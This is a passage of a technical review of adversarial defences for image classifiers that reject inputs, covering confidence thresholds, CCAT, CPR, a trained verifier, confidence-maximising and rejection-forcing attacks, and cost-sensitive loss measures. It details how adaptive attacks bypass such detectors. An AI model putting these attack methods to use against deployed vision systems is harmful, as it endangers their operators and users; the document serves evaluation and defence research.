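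Tramèr's hypothetical defence A would still set a record, but by a smaller margin. The ResNet-18 of Amini and colleagues had about 44% of its accuracy drop at 8/255 by a budget of 4/255. If the record network behaves similarly, its robust accuracy at 4/255 is about 85%, compared with 79% in Tramèr's paper and 90% for defence A.

Several of the real claims can be assessed without such an estimate, because robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10, the claims of 81% at 10/255 and 80% at 13/255 exceed today's record at the smaller budget of 8/255, and the claim of 90% at an L2 budget of 0.85 exceeds the record at 0.5. The claim of 96% at 2/255 is slightly above the 95.76% that the best L∞ network of Wu, Song and colleagues achieves on clean images. A network trained for smaller perturbations might do better on clean images, but to reach 96% robust accuracy it would have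 to lose almost no accuracy under attack.

RobustBench has no ranking for CIFAR-10 at the L2 budgets of 1.45 and 2 that matter for the two worked examples. To match the 75% implied by Miller and colleagues, the record network could lose only 12 points of accuracy as the budget grew from 0.5 to 1.45. Earlier networks lost accuracy much faster. The classifier in Tramèr's survey fell from 66% at 0.85 to 30% at 1.45. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), a ResNet-18 trained for L2 attacks fell from 67.4% at 0.5 to 40.7% at 1. Both worked examples therefore very probably still imply record accuracy, though the gaps of 45 and 46 points have presumably narrowed.

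Two of the implied ImageNet results have since been exceeded. Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter network on more than a billion web images and reached 71.0% at 4/255 and 70.4% at an L2 budget of 2. The implied results were 68% at 1/255 and 67% at an L2 budget of 0.5, against attacks a quarter as large. The claimed 76% at 5/255 has still not been reached.

Tramèr's argument assumes a fixed amount of training data, whereas Wang and colleagues used about a thousand times more images than ImageNet contains. Even without the extra data, though, the 68% claim would probably no longer stand out. The record network in the RobustBench ranking, trained on ImageNet alone, has 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.12% at 4/255. Its accuracy at 1/255 should be much closer to the clean figure, since the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had lost only 3.5 of its eventual 15.7 points by that stage.

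Seven of the 12 papers still have at least one result that certainly or very probably implies a classifier better than any now known. One paper's only claim, at an L2 budget of 1 on ImageNet, no longer implies one, and the other four papers are unclear. The most likely explanation for the remaining results is still the one Tramèr gave in 2022. Most of the papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and several of the detectors failed once other researchers designed attacks for them.

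## Do these defences survive attacks that maximise confidence?

Well before Tramèr's survey, researchers had good reason to distrust tests that use fixed attacks, which ignore the detector. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten published detectors and bypassed all of them. A fair test of a confidence threshold needs an attacker who searches for inputs that the classifier misclassifies with the highest confidence.

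### What went wrong in the early tests

Designers of early detectors typically ran a standard attack on the classifier, then checked whether the detector could tell the resulting images from clean ones. It often could, because standard attacks leave traces. Carlini and Wagner found that an adversarial example need not have those traces. They wrote loss functions that included the detector's score, so that the same gradient steps changed the label and made the image look clean to the detector. *Learning to Verify* (2026) likewise warns that a detector may appear effective against attacks on the classifier alone, then fail once the attacker's objective includes the detector's score.

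Carlini and Wagner also tried an attacker who did not know that a detector existed, and some of the ten detectors failed even then. They meant this to show how weak those detectors were. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that the pair regretted not saying so explicitly and asked other researchers not to cite their paper to justify testing against such an attacker.

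Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence, except possibly a small secret that is easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. A fixed threshold doesn't qualify as such a secret if the attacker can see both the confidence scores and the rejections, because the attacker can then estimate it with a few well-chosen queries.

Defenders claim that no attack works, but even a well-meant experiment can only show that particular attacks failed. An attack may fail because the defence is sound or because the tester chose a poor step size. Carlini and colleagues point out that such testing mistakes are very hard to notice, especially for someone who has spent months on the defence and wants it to work.

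### Why a wrong label is not enough

The usual definition of an adversarial example requires only a wrong label, and many attacks stop as soon as they have one. The attack that Carlini and Wagner used on defensive distillation has a setting for how far to go beyond that point. The default is 0 in CleverHans, a software library for testing defences, according to the documentation of its *attacks module*. Higher values change the image more and make the network misclassify it more strongly.

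The setting is a margin m between the wrong class's logit and the largest of the other logits. If these two classes have nearly all the probability between them, the confidence in the wrong answer is about

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

which is 0.50 for a margin of 0, 0.90 for a margin of 2.2 and 0.99 for a margin of 4.6.

Suppose someone tests a threshold of 0.9 using the attack's default setting. The attack returns images with a confidence near 0.5, so the threshold rejects them and the defence looks perfect. The test would give the same result even if a few more attack steps would raise the network's confidence in the wrong class to 0.99.

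Standard PGD keeps lowering the probability of the true class after the classifier picks a wrong label, rather than raising the probability of a wrong class. This is why CCAT looked almost perfect against it on MNIST.

### The MaxConfidence attack

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed an attack, MaxConfidence, specifically for models with a confidence threshold. It runs a separate search for each wrong class k:

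$$x_k=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} f_k(x')\qquad (k\ne y)$$

The attack then keeps whichever $x_k$ has the highest probability for its wrong class. With ten classes, this takes nine searches per image. According to CleverHans, which includes an implementation, the attack gives the highest possible failure rate for every threshold above 0.5 if each search finds the true maximum.

If some perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer that is accepted at threshold τ, then some wrong class k has a probability of at least τ there. The search for class k finds a point where k's probability is at least as high. Because τ is above 0.5, no other class can have a higher probability at that point, so the network predicts k with enough confidence to be accepted. The attack therefore succeeds whenever any attack could.

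This argument fails for thresholds below 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 0.35. At one point within the budget, the network gives 0.50 to the true class and 0.45 to a wrong one, so it classifies the point correctly. At another, it gives 0.40 to the same wrong class and 0.30 each to the true class and a third class, so it misclassifies the point with enough confidence to pass the threshold. MaxConfidence returns the first point, because 0.45 is more than 0.40, and misses the error at the second.

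An evaluator can run the attack once, without choosing a threshold first, and then read off the error for every threshold from 0.5 upwards. This makes it easy to plot errors under attack against rejections of clean inputs, which is useful because Carlini and colleagues want anyone who proposes a rejection rule to show how the choice of threshold affects clean accuracy.

Stutz and colleagues used a similar objective for CCAT, but with a single search for the highest probability of any wrong class. In theory, both versions have the same maximum, because the order of maximising over classes and perturbations doesn't matter. In practice, a single search tends to favour whichever wrong class currently has the highest probability, and may miss one that starts lower but could end higher, whereas nine separate searches try each wrong class individually.

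The optimality result holds only if the searches find the true maximum. No gradient method guarantees this on a deep network, and the main issue with CCAT is whether the searches come close.

### Other rules need other objectives

The same idea extends to rejection rules that use something besides confidence. Chen and colleagues wrote an attack for each defence they compared. Each attack runs a separate search for each wrong class j and maximises logarithms of probabilities.

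| Rejection rule | What the attacker maximises for class j |
|---|---|
| Confidence threshold, including CCAT | $\log f_j(x)$ |
| Rectified confidence | $\log\,[A(x)\,f_j(x)]$ |
| Extra abstain class | $\log f_j(x)$, with the abstain class included in the softmax |
| CPR | $\log f_j(x)+\log f_j(T(x))$ |

Here A(x) is the output of Pang and colleagues' additional head, and T(x) is the end point of CPR's own search around the input.

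CPR is awkward to attack because T(x) is the result of ten PGD steps and has no convenient gradient. Chen and colleagues ran those steps exactly when they computed the objective, but treated T(x) as equal to x when they computed the gradient. This seems a reasonable approximation, since on CIFAR-10 the two points differ by at most 0.0055 in any value. The combined objective was the most effective of their attacks on CPR on all three datasets, and CPR still outperformed a plain threshold. This is encouraging, though Chen and colleagues designed both the attack and the defence.

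An objective that maximises confidence does not guarantee a strong attack. In 2020, researchers circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, whose designers had all tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. The researchers concluded that adapting an attack cannot be automated, because it must be carefully tuned to each defence.

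Maximising confidence can be the wrong strategy against a detector that checks whether an image's internal features look typical of the predicted class, because extreme confidence may itself look odd. The attacker can instead choose a clean image of another class as a guide and alter the attacked image until its features match the guide's. CleverHans includes this type of attack, called a feature adversary.

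Still, high confidence alone has defeated a surprising number of detectors. One detector compared the answers of two networks and rejected an image if they disagreed. A 2019 attack broke it by making images to fool only the first network. The attack picked a wrong label at random, made an image that the first network confidently gave that label, and checked whether the second network agreed. If not, it tried again. It succeeded every time, with a median of 25 attempts.

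Stutz and colleagues got similar results with two detectors that use internal features. One measures the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from a class's average features scaled by how much those features normally vary. The other measures local intrinsic dimensionality, which is based on how the distances to neighbouring examples are spread out. With at most 1% of correctly classified clean images rejected, the Mahalanobis detector had confidence-thresholded robust errors of 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and 73.0% on SVHN, and the local intrinsic dimensionality detector had errors of 99.0% and 91.0%. The attacks targeted only the classifier's outputs, so attacking the detectors' own scores would presumably have raised the errors further.

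### How CCAT's designers attacked it

CCAT's evaluation was much more demanding than those of most of the detectors in Tramèr's survey. Stutz and colleagues aimed to follow Carlini and colleagues' advice. Their main attack was PGD on the confidence objective, with 1,000 steps from each of 11 starting points. They also used standard PGD with 50 restarts, several attacks that need no gradients, and 5,000 random perturbations per image. On SVHN, this came to 84 runs across seven L∞ attacks.

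They then counted an image as broken if any run had broken it. This matters when attacks succeed on different images. If one attack breaks images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another breaks images 21 to 50, each has a 30% success rate, but an attacker who can use both breaks 50% of the images.

On SVHN, the difference was large for CCAT and small for adversarial training. The figures are confidence-thresholded robust errors.

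| Network | Best single run | Next four runs | All runs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.1% | 51.4–52.0% | 56.0% |
| CCAT | 23.6% | 12.5–13.7% | 39.1% |

One good attack run is nearly enough to measure the robustness of the adversarially trained network. For CCAT, the best run found little more than half of the errors that all the runs together found. Stutz and colleagues took this to mean that CCAT is harder to attack, which is true in the sense that an attacker needs more computing time.

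But the same gap shows that the attacks fell well short of the optimum. CCAT's threshold on SVHN was about 0.6, so the optimality result for confidence-maximising attacks applies, and a perfect search would have broken every image that any of the other runs broke. Even the best run fell at least 15 percentage points short of that, so there is little reason to think that the 84 runs together found every image that could be broken.

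### A stronger attack on CCAT

Chen and colleagues retrained CCAT with the original settings and attacked it with the first objective in their table. For each of the nine wrong classes, they ran 200 steps of PGD with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. They started from the clean image and from five random points, and repeated everything with three step sizes. For comparison, they ran a version of the original attack with 1,000 steps and 10 random restarts.

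The table gives robust accuracy with detection for both attacks. The column for the original tests shows 100% minus the confidence-thresholded error that Stutz and colleagues reported for all their attacks combined. These figures are only roughly comparable with the others because the measure differs slightly and Stutz and colleagues allowed 1% of clean inputs to be rejected on every dataset, whereas Chen and colleagues allowed 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The last column shows results for an adversarially trained network with a plain confidence threshold, under Chen and colleagues' attacks.

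| Dataset and L∞ budget | CCAT, original tests | CCAT, original attack rerun | CCAT, new attack | Adversarial training with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.6% | 88.5% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 88.1% | 85.3% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| SVHN, about 0.03 | 60.9% | 64.1% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| SVHN, about 0.06 | 46.9% | 62.3% | 9.1% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, about 0.03 | 31.6% | 43.7% | 27.7% | 50.0% |
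| CIFAR-10, about 0.06 | 7.6% | 38.2% | 8.8% | 10.5% |

CCAT's robustness drops most on SVHN, where it had looked best. Under the old attack, it seemed 18 points more robust than adversarial training at the training budget, and it lost almost nothing when the budget doubled. The new attack removes both advantages. At the doubled budget, robust accuracy is 9.1% under the new attack, compared with 62.3% under the old one. CCAT was supposed to keep confidence low beyond the training budget, but it mostly does not, at least in L∞.

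On CIFAR-10, the drop from 43.7% to 27.7% overstates how much the new attack reveals. Stutz and colleagues had used many attacks together, and their results already implied a robust accuracy of only about 32% at the smaller budget and 8% at the larger one, so their original CIFAR-10 evaluation was fairly accurate. Running only their main attack would have been badly misleading, particularly at the larger budget.

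MNIST is the exception. CCAT lost about ten points to the new attack at a budget of 0.4, but it still protected three-quarters of the images, while the adversarially trained network protected none. The extrapolation argument therefore still has some support on MNIST, which is by far the easiest of the three datasets.

The comparison between the two attacks is uneven, because the one with separate targets took 32,400 gradient steps per image (nine classes, three step sizes, six starting points and 200 steps) and the rerun of the original attack took about 10,000. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists uneven computing budgets, mismatched models and unverified implementations among the reasons why tests of robustness are still unreliable. This experiment cannot show how much the separate targets, the step sizes and the extra computation each contributed to the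 improvement. The imbalance doesn't affect the conclusion about CCAT, because a successful attack within the perturbation budget counts against the defence however long it took to find.

The new attack was not optimal either. Chen and colleagues' final results for CCAT also include AutoAttack, which ignores the threshold. Adding AutoAttack changed nothing in five of the six cases above, but on SVHN at the doubled budget it lowered the robust accuracy from 9.1% to 5.5%. If both results are for the same network, as the matching figures elsewhere suggest, then on 36 of the 1,000 test images AutoAttack found accepted errors that the confidence-maximising search had missed.

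### Did the searches get stuck on flat ground?

A plausible reason CCAT is so hard to attack with gradients is that its training makes the output uniform over most of the perturbation budget. Stutz and colleagues describe the resulting predictions as almost flat near the budget's edge. A gradient search therefore gets very little guidance from the area around its starting point towards any confident wrong answer that may exist within the budget.

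This explanation is an inference, since neither Stutz and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested it directly, but two details fit it. Attacks on adversarial training needed only 200 steps, while attacks on CCAT needed up to 1,000. The best single attack run on SVHN also started from the clean image, where CCAT's confidence changes steeply, rather than from a random point further out.

The original attack also used backtracking, as CCAT's training does, discarding any step that fails to raise the objective. Stutz and colleagues found that this stopped the search from oscillating and reached higher confidence in the same number of steps. However, backtracking may make it harder for the search to leave a small local maximum in an otherwise flat region. In Chen and colleagues' rerun of this attack, the initial step size was 0.001, about a thirtieth of the budget on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Their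 new attack also tried steps of 0.01, about a third of the budget, which could be large enough to cross a flat region.

The logarithm in the new objective probably matters less than it seems to. For a given class j,

$$\nabla \log f_j(x)=\frac{\nabla f_j(x)}{f_j(x)}$$

so the gradient has the same direction with or without the logarithm. PGD in L∞ usually looks only at the sign of each component, and the signs are the same too. If $f_j$ is 0.0001, the logarithm makes the gradient 10,000 times larger, which can help with rounding errors and can change how momentum combines successive steps. But it doesn't create a slope where there is none. If flatness was the problem, the separate targets and larger steps are more likely to have solved it.

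A stalled attack is easy to mistake for a successful defence. According to the extrapolation argument, CCAT's robustness should hardly change as the budget grows, but a search that has stalled on a flat surface produces the same result. In the rerun on SVHN, doubling the budget lowered robust accuracy by only 1.8 points. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the budget until the attack succeeds on every image, and checking that the success rate rises along the way. Such a small change would normally be a warning about the attack, but it is also what we would expect if the extrapolation argument is right.

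Stutz and colleagues' published results also show that their L2 attacks on CCAT were too weak. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, every perturbation within their L∞ budget of 0.03 has an L2 length of at most about 1.66, so it is also within their L2 budget of 2. The true L2 error should therefore be at least as high as the L∞ error, but CCAT's reported error was 10 points lower in L2 on SVHN and 16 points lower on CIFAR-10. The denominator of the confidence-thresholded error can differ between the two tests, but that could account for only a few points. The L2 attacks must have missed errors that the L∞ attacks found. This explains at least part of CCAT's apparent strength against L2 attacks, which was one of the main arguments for it.

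CCAT may still do better against L2 attacks than adversarial training, which had errors above 98% on both datasets. Chen and colleagues tested only L∞ attacks, so their results don't show whether it does. The original L2 figures are best read as lower limits on the error.

Researchers proposed a more general safeguard in 2022. The evaluator modifies the defence so that adversarial examples are known to exist, then checks whether the attack finds them. If it doesn't, its failure against the real defence isn't evidence that the defence is robust. The researchers estimated that this test would have exposed eleven of thirteen weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers. The test can show that an evaluation is inadequate, but passing it doesn't prove that the defence works.

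### A verifier trained against the attacker

*Learning to Verify*, from November 2026, also rejects inputs, but uses a second network to check the classifier's answer. The classifier is an ordinary one and stays fixed, while the second network, the verifier, starts as a copy of it and then trains on images designed to fool them both. The classifier chooses a class for each new image, and the system rejects the image if the verifier gives that class too little probability.

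For an image with true class y, training picks a wrong target class r and looks for a perturbed image u that minimises

$$L(f(u),r)-L(v(u),y)+0.05\,G(u,r)$$

where f is the classifier, v is the verifier and L is cross-entropy. The first term pushes the classifier towards the target class. The second pushes the verifier away from the true class. G is small when the classifier's internal activations look like those of a clean image of class r, so the third term makes the image harder to tell apart from the real thing. The verifier then learns to give the true label for this image, while a further term keeps its output on clean images close to the classifier's.

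The verifier is an adversarially trained network, and the system compares its prediction with that of a more accurate but more fragile classifier. On CIFAR-10, the classifier labels about 93% of clean images correctly and the verifier 86%.

The table shows bypass rates averaged over three training runs, with thresholds set to reject about 5% of clean images. L∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255 targeted each detector's own score, and an L2 attack with a budget of 3 targeted the verifier. Energy is a score based on all the logits, not just the largest probability, and the activation classifier is a simple model for detecting attacks from internal activations. STL-10 is a dataset of larger photographs.

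| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, L∞ | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy, L∞ | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, L∞ | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Activation classifier, L∞ | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Verifier, L∞ | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, L2 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

Thresholding an ordinary network's confidence works as poorly against attacks in 2026 as it did in the earlier experiments. In a random pair of one attacked and one clean CIFAR-10 image, the attacked image has the lower confidence less than 3% of the time.

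The verifier is clearly better under L∞ attack, and nearly all of its advantage comes from training against the attacker. Without this training, the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8%, so a second network is not enough by itself. The activation signatures, which supply the third term above, did not help with detection. Removing them lowered the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 to 51.1%, but also made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

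The other detectors in the table had no adversarial training, so they are easy to beat. An adversarially trained classifier with a plain threshold is a harder comparison. Of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images, the fixed classifier gets 93 right. If attackers can get an accepted wrong answer on 57% of those 93, about 40 remain, and the detector rejects a few of these even when they are clean. That suggests a robust accuracy with detection of roughly 40% at best, compared with 50.0% for the adversarially trained network that Chen and colleagues tested at the same budget. The networks and tests differ, so this comparison is only rough, but the verifier's main advantage seems to be better accuracy on clean images.

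The size of the budget affects the L2 results, which also seem to reflect a failure to cope with an unfamiliar norm. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, perturbations within the L∞ budget have an L2 length of at most 1.74, so an L2 budget of 3 allows all of them and many larger ones. An attacker who spreads the L2 budget evenly can change each value by about 14/255.

STL-10 photographs have nine times as many values. At full size, spreading the same L2 budget evenly changes each value by less than 5/255, well below the L∞ limit. This could explain why the verifier stopped most L2 attacks on STL-10 but very few on the other datasets. *Learning to Verify* doesn't test this explanation, but the pattern is a reason not to treat 37.6% as evidence that the verifier handles L2 attacks well.

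The L∞ figures may also be too low. The bypass rate on CIFAR-10 was almost identical under three attacks (57.1%, 57.2% and 57.5%), although the verifier had trained against only one of them. The results may be this close because the attacks are similar. One of the other two refines images from AutoAttack with 80 steps of PGD against the detector, so it finishes in the same way as the attack used in training. The other is a similar gradient attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that running several nearly identical attacks adds little.

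The verifier is also trained against a different attack from the one it faces in use. The training attack lowers the verifier's probability for the true class, but an attacker in use has to raise its probability for one particular wrong class, because that is what the threshold checks. An image that splits the verifier's probability among several classes can satisfy the training attack and still be rejected in use. The verifier may therefore have trained on many examples that its threshold would have rejected. Stutz and colleagues avoided this in CCAT by using the confidence-maximising objective during training as well as testing.

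Finally, each test image had a single target class, fixed in advance, with 100 examples for each of the ten targets. This makes the results balanced and easy to compare. But some targets are much harder than others, and an attacker who would accept any wrong answer could choose the easiest. MaxConfidence would try all nine wrong classes and keep the most confident result. The bypass rate could then rise close to 100% if different images resist different targets, but would rise only slightly above 57% if the same images resist every target.

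## What should rejecting an input cost?

Robust error with detection, the bypass rate and the adversarial error used by Al Makdah and colleagues all count a rejected attack as a success for the defence. Chen and colleagues object that rejection often causes problems. If a self-driving car's classifier rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, the car may have no suitable response, and a person may have to adjust the speed. It seems odd to call this a success if the change was so small that a decent classifier could have read the sign.

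### Rejecting images that have hardly changed

Chen and colleagues' main example is CCAT on MNIST. At an L∞ budget of 0.4, CCAT has a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%, and it rejects only 1.8% of clean images. But they found that for 99.3% of the test images, CCAT rejects some version perturbed by at most 0.02, about five levels on the 8-bit scale.

CCAT's steep training target more or less implies this. At a perturbation of 0.02, a fifteenth of the training budget of 0.3, the target for the true class is only 0.55, well below the threshold of about 0.85 that Stutz and colleagues used on MNIST. The confidence of a network that matched its targets exactly would fall below this threshold at a perturbation of about 0.005. This fits quite well with the measurements of Chen and colleagues, who found almost no extra rejections within 0.004 of the clean image.

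With a gentler target, rejections would start at larger perturbations. If the exponent ρ were 1 instead of 10, the target would stay above 0.85 until the perturbation reached 0.05. However, a gentler target would probably weaken the extrapolation that the steep one is meant to encourage.

The 99.3% is also a worst-case figure. Someone who wanted CCAT to reject a digit could nearly always make it do so, but CCAT wouldn't necessarily reject most digits after a little ordinary camera noise.

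### A cost that depends on the size of the change

Chen and colleagues propose a rejection loss c(r), which is the cost of rejecting an input that the attacker has moved by a distance r. It lies between 0 and 1, where 1 is the cost of a wrong answer, and it never rises as r grows. They use two forms:

$$c_{\text{step}}(r)=\mathbf{1}\{r\le\alpha_0\varepsilon\},\qquad c_{\text{ramp}}(r)=\Big(1-\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{t}$$

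The step loss is 1 for perturbations up to a fraction α₀ of the budget and 0 beyond it. The ramp loss falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the perturbation grows, and falls faster for larger t. If the attacker has used a quarter of the budget, the loss for rejecting the input is 0.75 under the ramp with t = 1, 0.32 under the ramp with t = 4, and 0 under a step loss with α₀ = 0.1.

The total robust loss lets the attacker choose whichever outcome is worse for the defender:

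$$L=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\max\big\{\mathbf{1}\{g(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\},\ \mathbf{1}\{g(x+\delta)=\bot\}\,c(\|\delta\|)\big\}\Big]$$

An accepted wrong answer costs 1, and a rejection costs c at that distance.

Different applications need different loss functions, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a robustness curve, from which a user can compute any of them. The curve plots 1 − R(α) for α from 0 to 1. R(α) is the error from their bound for CPR, which counts rejecting a perturbed image as an error only if the perturbation is within αε. At α = 0 the curve gives robust accuracy with detection, and at α = 1 it gives ordinary robust accuracy, with every rejection counted as an error.

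To get from the curve to the loss, consider an image on which the attacker cannot get an accepted wrong answer. The attacker's best option is then the smallest perturbation that the detector rejects, because rejection costs most there. As α increases, R(α) rises by the share of images whose smallest rejected perturbation has just come within reach. If c falls from 1 at zero to 0 at the full budget, then

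$$L=R(0)+\int_0^1 c(\alpha\varepsilon)\,dR(\alpha)=-\int_0^1 R(\alpha)\,dc(\alpha\varepsilon)$$

where the second form follows from integration by parts. For the step loss this is simply R(α₀). For the ramp loss it is

$$L=t\int_0^1 R(\alpha)(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\,d\alpha,$$

which for t = 1 is the area under the error curve.

For example, CCAT's R on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 0.723 at α = 0, 0.729 at α = 0.01 and 1.000 from α = 0.05 onwards. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.992, the loss that Chen and colleagues report for the ramp with t = 1.

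### How the ranking changes

The table gives the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. In the step columns, a rejection adds as much loss as an error if the perturbation is within the stated share of that budget, and no loss otherwise.

| Network and rejection rule | Step, 0% | Step, 1% | Step, 5% | Step, 20% | Ramp, t = 4 | Ramp, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
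| CCAT | 0.723 | 0.729 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.992 |
| Adversarial training, confidence | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.503 | 0.515 |
| Adversarial training, rectified confidence | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.524 |
| TRADES, confidence | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.435 | 0.464 |
| TRADES, CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.430 | 0.457 |

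CCAT has the highest loss even when rejecting a perturbed image never counts as an error, and it fails on every image once rejecting perturbations of up to 5% of the budget does count. Counting these rejections as errors makes almost no difference to a confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network. We would expect this, since the network was trained to predict the true label throughout the budget.

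The 5% column is slightly artificial, because 5% of 8/255 is less than half a level on the 8-bit scale, too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. But CCAT's loss is also 1.000 at 15% and 20% of the budget, which allow changes of a whole level.

CPR, which rejects images close to the base classifier's decision boundary, does best in every column. Its consistency radius on CIFAR-10 is about 17% of the budget. If its distance test were exact, an image that no attack within the budget could turn into an accepted error would have to lie more than 83% of the budget from the boundary. The attacker would have to move that image by at least 65% of the budget to bring it within the consistency radius of the boundary and get it rejected, so none of the step losses in the table would penalize that rejection.

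On MNIST, the ranking of CPR and confidence thresholding depends on the loss function. At the training budget of 0.3, when rejecting perturbed images carries no penalty, CPR on the adversarially trained network has a loss of 0.039, compared with 0.084 for a confidence threshold on the same network. With the linear ramp, CPR's loss is 0.295 and the threshold's is 0.117. If every rejection counts as an error, CPR's robust accuracy is at most 12.3%, compared with 84.7% for the same classifier with no reject option. CPR's consistency radius is a third of the budget, so an attacker can bring most images close enough to the boundary for CPR to reject them, including many that the classifier would have labeled correctly.

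### When a wrong answer is much worse than none

A defender of CCAT can reply that all this is intended. In some systems, a refusal does far less harm than a mistake. If a face-recognition lock refuses a genuine user, the user tries again or finds a key, but if it accepts the wrong person, a stranger gets in. Such a system should arguably refuse a picture that someone has tampered with, however slightly.

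This reply can be tested by giving every rejection the same cost c, whatever the perturbation size. If an attacker can turn a share w of images into accepted errors and get all the others rejected, the loss is w + (1 − w)c, the highest possible for that w. CCAT is close to this limit, so at any c below 1 it does worse than any detector with a clearly smaller w, even one that rejects just as readily.

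On MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.4, CCAT's loss is about 0.245 + 0.755c. The adversarially trained network with a threshold has a loss of 1, because an attacker can get an accepted error on every image. CCAT is therefore better at any c below 1, and the reply succeeds. The reply fails on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where CCAT's loss is about 0.723 + 0.277c and the adversarially trained network's is at most 0.5 + 0.5c, which is lower at any c below 1. Most of CCAT's loss on CIFAR-10 comes from accepted errors, which a lower cost of rejection doesn't reduce.

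The training loss in *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) includes a rejection cost c, although Chen and colleagues list the paper among the studies that allow free rejection of perturbed inputs. Its attacker looks for the perturbation with the highest loss and may target both the classifier and a separate function that decides when to reject. The paper also describes a weaker attacker who targets only the classifier.

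Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, also charge a fixed cost d, between 0 and 0.5, at any perturbation size. They study two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a linear score s(x) with weights of length 1. The classifier rejects when s(x) is between −b and b. An L2 attack with budget ε can lower y·s(x) by at most ε, so the worst-case loss is

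$$(1-d)\,\mathbf{1}\{y\,s(x)<-b+\varepsilon\}+d\,\mathbf{1}\{y\,s(x)\le b+\varepsilon\}$$

With b = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and d = 0.2, the loss is 0 if y·s(x) is above 0.3, 0.2 if it is between −0.1 and 0.3, and 1 if it is below −0.1. A clean input at 0.25 is correctly classified and accepted, but its loss is still 0.2 because an attacker could push it into the rejection band.

This loss jumps between fixed values, so it gives no useful gradient for training, and in practice people train on a smoother substitute. A substitute is calibrated if nearly minimising it also nearly minimises the real loss. Shah and colleagues prove that no convex substitute, including the usual logistic loss, is calibrated for linear classifiers in this setting. They propose two non-convex losses with a double step and give empirical evidence that these are calibrated. They tested these losses only on synthetic data, so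 the result is mainly a warning that standard training may not minimise the loss a user cares about, even when the user can specify it exactly.

The fixed cost and the declining cost suit somewhat different purposes. Chen and colleagues assign a lower cost to rejecting large perturbations because those images are harder to classify, so their loss partly measures how much one can fairly expect of the classifier. This is useful for comparing defences, but somebody deciding whether to install one probably needs the fixed cost, because a car that cannot read a speed limit has the same problem whether the sign carries a faint pattern or a large sticker. They also acknowledge that the cost could depend on the input itself, and it surely would differ between a stop sign and a parking sign.

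### Attacks that cause rejection

Once rejection has a cost, some attackers will aim for it. They may want to stop a service from working, or to bury its human reviewers in rejected cases. Against a confidence threshold, the natural objective is the opposite of the confidence-maximising one:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\alpha\varepsilon}\ \max_k f_k(x+\delta)$$

The attacker no longer needs a wrong class, only a point where no class has a high probability. The inner maximum has awkward gradients when two classes are nearly tied, so Chen and colleagues replace the largest logit with a smooth approximation:

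$$\max_k z_k\approx\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\sum_k e^{\kappa z_k},\qquad \kappa=100$$

With ten classes, the approximation is at most 0.023 too high. The search uses as many steps and random starts as their attacks for accepted errors.

Here too, the attacker's objective depends on the rejection rule. For rectified confidence, the attacker lowers the product of the confidence and the second head's output. For an extra abstain class, the attacker raises that class's probability. CPR rejects an image when the class changes during its search, so one of the attacks looks for a point where some class has a high probability at the start of that search and a low probability at the end. Lowering the confidence was usually the strongest attack on CPR on SVHN and CIFAR-10, but it was far from the strongest on MNIST. With TRADES as the base network and every rejection counted as an error, it left 7.6% of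 MNIST images robust, while the attack on the change of class left 0.4%.

If the threshold is above 0.5, forcing a rejection never takes a larger change to the image than forcing an accepted error. Suppose an attacker has turned a confident "cat" into a confident "truck". The network's outputs change continuously along the straight line between the two images, so at some point the predicted class switches and the top two classes tie. Neither can then have a probability above 0.5, so the detector rejects the image at that point. That image is closer to the original than the attacker's final one.

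The total robust loss doesn't show how often this happens, because such images already count as errors. The adversarially trained network's steady loss of 0.50 on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't mean that an attacker can get only a few images rejected. An operator worried about denial of service would want a separate measure of the share of images that an attacker can get rejected, including those that can also become accepted errors.

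### Choosing the threshold

Defenders rarely state a cost when they set τ, and usually fix the clean rejection rate instead. Stutz and colleagues chose 1% because they considered it unacceptable to reject a significant share of correct answers, while Chen and colleagues allowed 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

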